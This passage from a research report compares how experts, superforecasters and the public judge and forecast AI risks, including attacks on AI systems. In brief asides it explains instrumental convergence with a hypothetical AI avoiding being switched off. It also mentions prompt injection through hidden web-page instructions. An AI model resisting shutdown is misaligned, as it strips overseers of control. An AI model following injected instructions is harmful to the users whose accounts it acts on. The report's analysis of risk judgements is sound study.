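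Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both did equally well, so they get equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80% by four to one. The combined forecast of heads rises to:

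0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The researcher then tests this forecast on the toss that was left out, which was tails. The same happens in reverse whenever a head is left out. The procedure gives more weight to whoever was wrong about the missing toss, so the weighted forecast looks worse than it is.

Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) avoided relying on this procedure by trying every possible way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of them (73%), and their combined score for calibration and information was on average about 2.5 times as high. This is good evidence that scores on some questions predict scores on similar ones, but weaker evidence about attack estimates, because researchers could answer all the test questions.

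Burgman and colleagues, who also favour testing experts, recommend seed questions that resemble the real ones as closely as possible, drawn from unpublished results, earlier case studies or data from other places. For attacks on AI, a company could use recent tests of its own models to find out who judges success rates well. Questions about how often criminals attempt attacks would be much harder to find. If there were enough questions of both kinds, it would make sense to weight experts separately on attempts and success rates.

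Experts may also object to being tested, but only one of the 124 people at the workshops refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

Weighting experts cannot correct a panel's estimate when everyone is wrong in the same direction. Cooke describes a medical study in which all eight experts scored poorly. Weights based on one or two seed questions did better than equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials, because an expert who got lucky on those questions could dominate the result. In the Baltic Cyber Shield study, Holm and colleagues suggest that giving the more accurate experts more weight would have improved the prediction. It would have, but every estimate for the observed scenario was at least 50%, so no weighted average of them could have been as low as the 33% that the attackers achieved.

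## How do experts and the public differ in the AI risks they see?

On average, AI experts see less risk in AI than the public does. But they see at least as much risk of criminals misusing AI as the public does. AI experts who have studied a particular danger also tend to worry about it more than their colleagues do. These comparisons don't measure whose judgements are more accurate.

### Dread and death tolls

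In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a panel of 15 risk experts ranked it 20th.

The psychologists argued that the experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths, while lay people's ratings followed other qualities of a hazard, such as dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity is strongest for new hazards whose effects are hard to see. If they are right, AI should worry the public more than the people who build it, because the public is much less familiar with it. The two groups would also mean partly different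 things by "risk", so their ratings could differ even if they agreed on the facts.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or more accurately. None of the studies matched the groups on age, sex, education or culture, all of which are associated with differences in how people rate risk.

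Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, use a study of the millennium bug to show how experts and lay people can differ in more than expertise. People feared that this flaw would crash computers on 1 January 2000. Of the experts, 93% were men, compared with 63% of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88% of them were highly educated, compared with 41% of the lay people. Any of these differences could have produced a gap in perceived risk. But matching the groups on these traits would misrepresent either the experts or the public, because computer experts are mostly young, educated men.

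The two critics then ran their own study, published as *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), in which insurance underwriters and university students judged the risk of various life-threatening events. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order, and Thomson and colleagues describe the underwriters' advantage as modest.

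### Pilots and trainees

Thomson and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of expertise. They compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who had flown 2,412 hours on average, with 28 trainees who had flown 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The experienced pilots were still older, with an average age of about 34, compared with 23 for the trainees.

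The pilots and trainees rated the riskiness of 13 incidents from 0 to 100. The pilots gave significantly lower ratings than the trainees to five of them, including electrical failures (30 compared with 50) and bird strikes (30 compared with 46). For four others, such as a loss of engine power, the pilots' average was slightly higher, though chance could explain the difference. Experience seems to have spread the ratings out instead of lowering all of them, since the pilots' averages ran from 30 to 81 and the trainees' from 46 to 82.

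So people with different levels of expertise can perceive risks differently even when their backgrounds are similar. Expertise may also bring overconfidence, which Thomson and colleagues suggest could explain why pilots with more flight hours chose riskier options in imagined scenarios.

### Seventy-one possible futures

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom were also in Germany. The figures below come from this preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, was published in *AI & Society* in 2026.

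Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
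| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and these differences are significant. Even so, the experts' average rating for overall value was slightly negative.

Rowe and Wright's criticism applies here too. About 79% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. The comparison of averages doesn't adjust for either difference. Sex alone is unlikely to explain the 15.4-point gap in perceived risk. The share of men differs by 31 percentage points, so men would have to rate the risks about 50 points lower than women, a quarter of the whole scale, to produce that gap. Sex, age and education together might still explain a good part of it. The data are public, so anyone could check at least the effects of age and sex.

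Fewer than half of the 119 people in the expert group described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Of the rest, 51 called themselves well-informed and 11 said they had basic knowledge of AI.

### How much does risk count?

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly perceived risks and benefits shape people's overall opinion of AI. If two members of the public see the same benefits but one rates the risks 10 points higher, that person's overall rating will be about 3.6 points lower on average. Rating the benefits 10 points lower would reduce it by about 7 points, so the public gives risk about half the weight of benefit. For experts, the reductions are about 2 points for risk and 6.2 points for benefit, so they give risk about a third of the weight of benefit.

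Brauner and colleagues put experts and the public into one regression and added a term for group membership. That term can show whether the two groups value AI differently at the same levels of risk and benefit, but not whether they weigh risk or benefit differently. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the groups differ in how heavily they weigh risk by nearly three standard errors, so that difference is probably real. The difference in how heavily they weigh benefit could be chance.

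Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may lead people to give its risks less weight. Alternatively, people who are less bothered by the risks may be more willing to make a career of AI.

### Crime, war and loss of control

The averages hide large differences between scenarios. The table shows those closest to security and attack, along with two everyday uses for comparison.

| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
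|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| determines warfare | 39.8 | 23.8 | 72.0 | 66.4 |
| supervises our behavior in public | 70.8 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 45.8 |
| knows everything about me | 34.6 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| independently drives automobiles | 60.2 | 68.9 | −11.1 | 36.1 |
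| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 45.9 |

Both groups rated misuse by criminals as the riskiest of all 71 scenarios, and the experts rated it as more likely and riskier than the public did. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the nine-point gap in risk could easily be due to chance, but the 23-point gap in likelihood is less likely to be. These ratings are not probabilities. The experts' 90.5, for example, corresponds to an average answer of about 5.8 on the original scale from 1 to 6.

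The experts rated 17 of the 71 scenarios as riskier than the public did. Many of these involve people using AI against others or to influence them, as in crime, war, surveillance and control of the news. The public saw much more risk than the experts in machines acting on their own, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and medical systems that choose treatments. There were exceptions, such as AI that can "recreate itself", which worried the experts somewhat more than the public.

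The experts' average risk ratings were also more spread out, much like the pilots'. They ran from −59.6, for AI being humorous, to 77.8, while the public's ran from −22.5 to 68.4. Averages of 25 people vary more by chance than averages of more than 200, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

A low rating can mean that someone considers an event harmless or that they consider it unlikely. The experts rated the destruction of humanity as a smaller personal risk than AI writing news stories (30.7, compared with 70.2), which makes sense only if they took into account how unlikely they thought humanity's destruction was. Their lower rating for loss of control may also reflect how likely they thought it was more than how bad it would be.

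None of the scenarios describes an attack on an AI system. "Misused by criminals" suggests fraud with deepfakes or chatbots more than poisoning or evasion, although some respondents may have thought of criminals fooling a bank's AI. The result therefore shows only that people can be optimistic about AI in general and still be highly concerned about crime.

### A wider gap in the United States

The Pew Research Center (2025) put similar questions to about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 US adults. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected to be harmed, and a third were unsure. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years (73%, compared with 23% of the public).

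The two groups agreed more about news and elections, where few in either group expected AI to do good. This fits the German experts' worry about AI writing the news. But the question about personal benefit or harm measures the balance between the two, so someone who feared attacks on AI but expected even larger benefits from it would count as an optimist.

Answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 2,519 US adults conducted in October 2025, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. *Communications of the ACM* describes a similar difference in an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, where 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers and 28% expected a major impact on themselves. A company that asked its engineers about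 their own system and its customers about AI in society could find a gap even if everyone held the same views.

### Experts who had never heard of the danger

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared AI experts with one another. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

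One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when off. Most participants (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Only 21% said they knew it fairly well or well, which Field's abstract incorrectly reports as the share who "had heard of" it.

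People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in agreement. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than humans). Among those who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

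Field writes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But a handful of safety researchers could account for most of the correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Their published averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them among the roughly 86 people who stated their occupation.

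Suppose the safety researchers' familiarity with instrumental convergence averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and everyone else's averaged 1.1. Suppose also that familiarity made no difference to anyone's views within either group. If familiarity has a standard deviation of 1.3 (agreement has a published one of 1.19), the correlation would be:

−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.19

Here 0.08 and 0.92 are the two groups' shares of the sample, and 2.4 and 1.7 are the gaps between their averages. The result is close to the published −0.23, even though in this example learning about the idea changes nobody's mind. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much remains among ordinary machine learning researchers.

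Field also ran a small experiment on whether information changes minds. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that did not mention catastrophic risk. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence that information doesn't change minds, because the experiment would have missed all but a large effect. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per passage.

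The familiarity question also partly measured vocabulary. Just over half of the participants agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about the term, so some must have held the idea without knowing its name.

### Compared with whom?

Brauner and colleagues and the Pew Research Center both found that AI experts saw less risk or expected less harm than the public did. Field compared AI experts with one another and found that those who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. Similarly, in the survey of 139 practitioners, those who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning (AML) rated attacks as more relevant than the others did.

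These results are compatible. Suppose average concern about some danger is 60 out of 100 among the public, 55 among the tenth of AI experts who specialise in it, and 35 among the other AI experts. The average for all AI experts is then 37, well below the public's, even though the specialists are much more worried than their colleagues. The specialists in this example are less worried than the public, but the real order is unknown because none of these studies asked all three groups the same question.

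General AI expertise also probably does not lower concern about attacks in particular. The German experts' lower average came mostly from other subjects, and they thought criminal misuse was more likely than the public did. In the survey of 139 practitioners, those who had taken ordinary machine learning courses were also more concerned about some attacks, though missing answers may explain part of the difference. An engineer can expect AI to improve medicine and still think someone will try to fool her company's fraud filter.

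Specialists aren't always more concerned, either. The helicopter pilots knew far more about accidents than the trainees did, but rated several kinds of accident as less risky than the trainees did. This is possibly because pilots take up flying because they want to fly, while many people take up AI safety because they worry about AI. Most of Field's safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, which is unlikely to attract people who don't believe AI is dangerous. AML courses may also attract people who are already worried.

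Selection of this kind could produce both patterns without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 students are evenly divided between optimists and pessimists about AI. If 60 of the optimists and 20 of the pessimists become AI researchers, pessimists make up 25% of the researchers but 52% of everyone else. If three of those 60 optimists and nine of those 20 pessimists then specialise in the dangers of AI, pessimists make up 75% of the specialists but only 16% of the other AI researchers. A survey would find AI researchers less worried than the public and specialists more worried than both, as it would if knowledge had caused the differences.

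Experts' employers may also affect how they judge risk. Toxicologists in industry, universities and government judge the risks of chemicals differently, although they have much the same training.

Knowledge may still have an effect of its own, and that effect could depend on what people learn. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. They also cite one by Novozhilova and colleagues in which people with more technical competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more. Learning how to use a tool could well make people less concerned, while learning how it fails could make them more concerned.

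Researchers could learn more about the effect of training by asking specialists about risks outside their field. If people trained in adversarial machine learning rate poisoning as a greater risk than other engineers do, but rate job losses and driverless cars the same, general pessimism can't explain the difference. They might still have chosen the training because they were already worried about attacks. If they rate everything as riskier, their training probably explains less of the difference.

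## Which groups have been more accurate when forecasts about AI were scored?

In a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an accurate record in earlier tournaments) were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of machine learning and security specialists' accuracy, or any scored forecasts of attacks on AI systems.

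### How to score a forecast

Researchers can score a forecast only if the question specifies in advance what will count as the answer. A question "resolves" when that answer is known. For example, in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict the best score an AI system would reach on a set of competition mathematics problems by 1 January 2025. The answer was 94.8%, and the users' combined forecast was 95%.

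That looks almost perfect, but users could update their forecasts until the question closed, when much of the answer was probably public. Anyone who said 95% in 2021 showed far more skill than someone who said it just before the close. A fair comparison between groups therefore needs forecasts from the same date.

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. When the answer is a number, forecasters can state percentiles instead. For example, a 75th percentile of 40 means they see a 75% chance that the answer is below 40. Suppose two people forecast the best score on a coding test, and the answer turns out to be 33%:

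| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 8% | 14% | 22% | 24 |
| Second forecaster | 15% | 25% | 40% | 10.25 |

A common rule multiplies each miss by a weight and adds up the results. If the answer is above the stated value, the weight is the percentile (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75). If the answer is below it, the weight is one minus the percentile:

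First: 0.25 × (33 − 8) + 0.5 × (33 − 14) + 0.75 × (33 − 22) = 24

Second: 0.25 × (33 − 15) + 0.5 × (33 − 25) + 0.25 × (40 − 33) = 10.25

This rule penalizes a 75th percentile that is too low three times as much per point as one that is too high. The answer should exceed the 75th percentile only a quarter of the time, so the two penalties balance when forecasters say what they believe. Rules that reward honesty in this way are called proper scoring rules.

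Researchers can't simply average penalties that are in different units, such as those for a question about test scores and one about the price of hydrogen. They can instead measure how many standard deviations each person's score on a question is from the typical score, then average those distances.

Correlated questions are a harder problem. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about mathematics, general knowledge and reading tests for the same reason. If one group's lead on any question has a correlation of r with its lead on any other, n questions are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. For 38 questions and a correlation of only 0.1:

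38 / (1 + 37 × 0.1) = 8.1

A comparison based on 38 questions can therefore be nearly as uncertain as one based on eight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part.

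*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as mostly people who worked on these threats in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another discussion, after which participants could change their answers. These joint discussions may have narrowed any gap between superforecasters and experts that came from differences in knowledge.

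By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
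| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were more accurate on all four questions, giving the actual results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, although they also thought each result less likely than not. If the questions were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts had better judgement about AI. But all four results could reflect a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Participants made their last forecasts about a month before the release of ChatGPT. If the four results count as one, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only about three.

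The experts may also have done better because they expected more from technology in general. That expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

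The climate experts and the AI experts were presumably mostly different people. But if specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, they will look better informed when that field happens to change rapidly.

Across the short-range questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores are roughly normally distributed and equally spread in both groups, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse one about 55% of the time. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which put them at about the 3rd percentile.

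### Simple rules were hard to beat

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

The same problem would arise in a tournament about rare attacks. Suppose there are 20 independent questions about attacks, each with a true probability of 3%. A well-informed forecaster says 3% every time, and someone who ignores the danger says 0%. The chance that none of the attacks happens is:

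0.97²⁰ = 0.54

The person who ignores the danger gets the better Brier score more than half the time. Only a much larger set of questions would reliably show that the other person knew more.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. The median did not beat the algorithm that continued the trend, though there was weak evidence that it beat the one that predicted no change.

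Earlier research on political forecasts also found little advantage for specialists. According to *Long range subjective probability*, experts forecasting within their own field struggled to outperform experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. But the paper warns that reviewers often exaggerated the poor performance of the experts, who did better than random guessing.

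*2025 in AI predictions* checked public predictions about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025, and found that most had overestimated AI's capabilities. The author notes that people who publish bold predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. The tournament's participants were also a selected group, so neither result represents AI specialists in general.

Accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions has so far not helped to show whose long-term risk estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The experts' better forecasts of test scores are therefore little reason to prefer their estimates of AI catastrophe. A weak link could still exist, because chance makes scores from 38 questions unreliable.

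More questions will resolve in 2030, but some are less direct tests of AI knowledge than others. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A forecaster could be right about the technology but still be wrong about whether Bostrom will use the term.

### A panel with monthly forecasts

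A newer project could eventually provide a better comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy that has answered monthly surveys since June 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The researchers found few significant differences between the forecasts of the four kinds of expert. This suggests that training in computer science does not by itself lead to very different expectations about AI, at least among people prominent enough to be invited. But security specialists were not one of the four groups, so we can't tell from the panel's published categories whether they would forecast differently.

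Few people on the recruitment lists took part. Among industry professionals, 57 of the 1,640 listed completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for observable differences between participants and those who didn't take part. This may not correct for differences in interest, for example if people who follow AI closely were more willing to join.

The panel also pays participants partly according to their accuracy, using proper scoring rules, which gives them a reason to think carefully. But the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. If superforecasters turn out to be the most accurate, some of their advantage may come from spending more time rather than from better judgement.

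### Two early tests of the panel

In late 2025, survey participants predicted the best score AI would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

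A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each. The median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The forecast was still much too low, but one small test isn't enough to judge how well experts understand AI progress in general. The institute's account also gives no medians for superforecasters or the public on the 2026 question, so we can't tell from it which group was closest.

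The second test does allow a comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, participants predicted the longest task that any model would manage at that success rate by the end of the year.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
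|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected it to at least double by December. It had more than doubled by 8 May, when METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some participants may have answered after seeing that result.

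The public's median was already slightly too low in May, but this does not establish that the public was the least accurate. If the final figure were 3.1 hours, the public would be closest. If it were eight hours, the experts would be wrong by 4.6 hours, the superforecasters by 4.5 and the public by 5. Those errors are so similar that readers could infer little about the groups' knowledge from their ranking.

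Some of the panel's other questions do not resolve by outside measurement. One asks whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Scoring forecasts on this question would partly reward people for predicting their colleagues' opinions. After readers objected to how *Introducing LEAP* described such forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the wording.

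Murphy and colleagues leave comparing the groups' accuracy to future work. The institute does not appear to have published such scores yet, so the tournament remains its only scored comparison of experts, superforecasters and the public on AI.

### Forecasts of crime and harm

The panel has also forecast cybercrime, but the outcomes aren't known yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median forecasts of the losses that victims will report to the FBI. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025.

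| Year | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Only one of the two columns can be checked, because AI progress cannot be both slow and rapid. If progress is rapid and losses reach $70 billion in 2031, the experts will have forecast the total correctly, but nobody will know whether losses would have been $46 billion under slow progress. The total therefore cannot confirm the experts' estimate of how much rapid progress adds to crime, which is the difference between the columns.

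Also, these forecasts are about losses from online crime as a whole. Many participants expected AI-enabled deception such as deepfakes to increase those losses, but an attack that copies a company's model might never appear in the FBI's figures. No known study compares how accurately people from different backgrounds forecast cyberattacks or attacks on AI systems.

Participants in the same survey estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Participants most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to be the cause.

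In the German and American surveys, AI experts were less worried than the public overall. The panel's experts were also generally more optimistic, with 57.5% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But they gave a higher probability to a major harmful event than the public did. Those forecasts could be scored early if such an event happens, but otherwise nobody can score them until after 2050.

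### From AI progress to attack risk

An error about AI progress changes an estimate of attack risk only through further assumptions. The malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues provides an example. Suppose someone expects the best model to solve security puzzles that take the fastest human team 42 minutes, but it can actually solve one that takes five and a half hours. Using the average estimates of the workshop's two groups, the corrected chance that criminals succeed would be:

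Group A: 72% instead of 42%

Group B: 38% instead of 28%

Correcting the same mistake adds 30 percentage points under one group's assumptions and 10 under the other's. Even someone who predicted the model's ability perfectly would have to choose between 72% and 38%. A forecaster's record of predicting programming test results also does not show whether they know how often criminals will attack or how much harm each successful attack will do.

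*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain capability levels, such as matching expert teams on a virology test.

Suppose an expert accepts these two figures, takes 0.3% as the risk if AI falls short, and sees a 20% chance that AI will reach the required level. The overall estimate is then:

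0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%

If AI does reach that level, this expert should nearly triple the estimate, to 1.5%. The test results would correct the 20% but could not show whether 1.5% was right. An event with that annual probability happens about once every 67 years, so checking the estimate would take a very long time.

When a forecaster has underestimated AI progress, it can be unclear whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk of attacks on AI systems. A more capable assistant may be better at recognising hidden instructions in a web page. But its owner may trust it with payments as well as email, which would make a successful prompt injection more damaging and give criminals more reason to try. The forecaster might therefore have overestimated the chance that a single attempt works and underestimated the number of attempts.

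A tournament could ask, for example, what share of a fixed set of hidden instructions the best assistant will follow next year, and how many accounts a company will close for trying to copy its model. If the organisers also recorded participants' training, they could use the scores to compare machine learning specialists with security specialists, a comparison that is currently missing.
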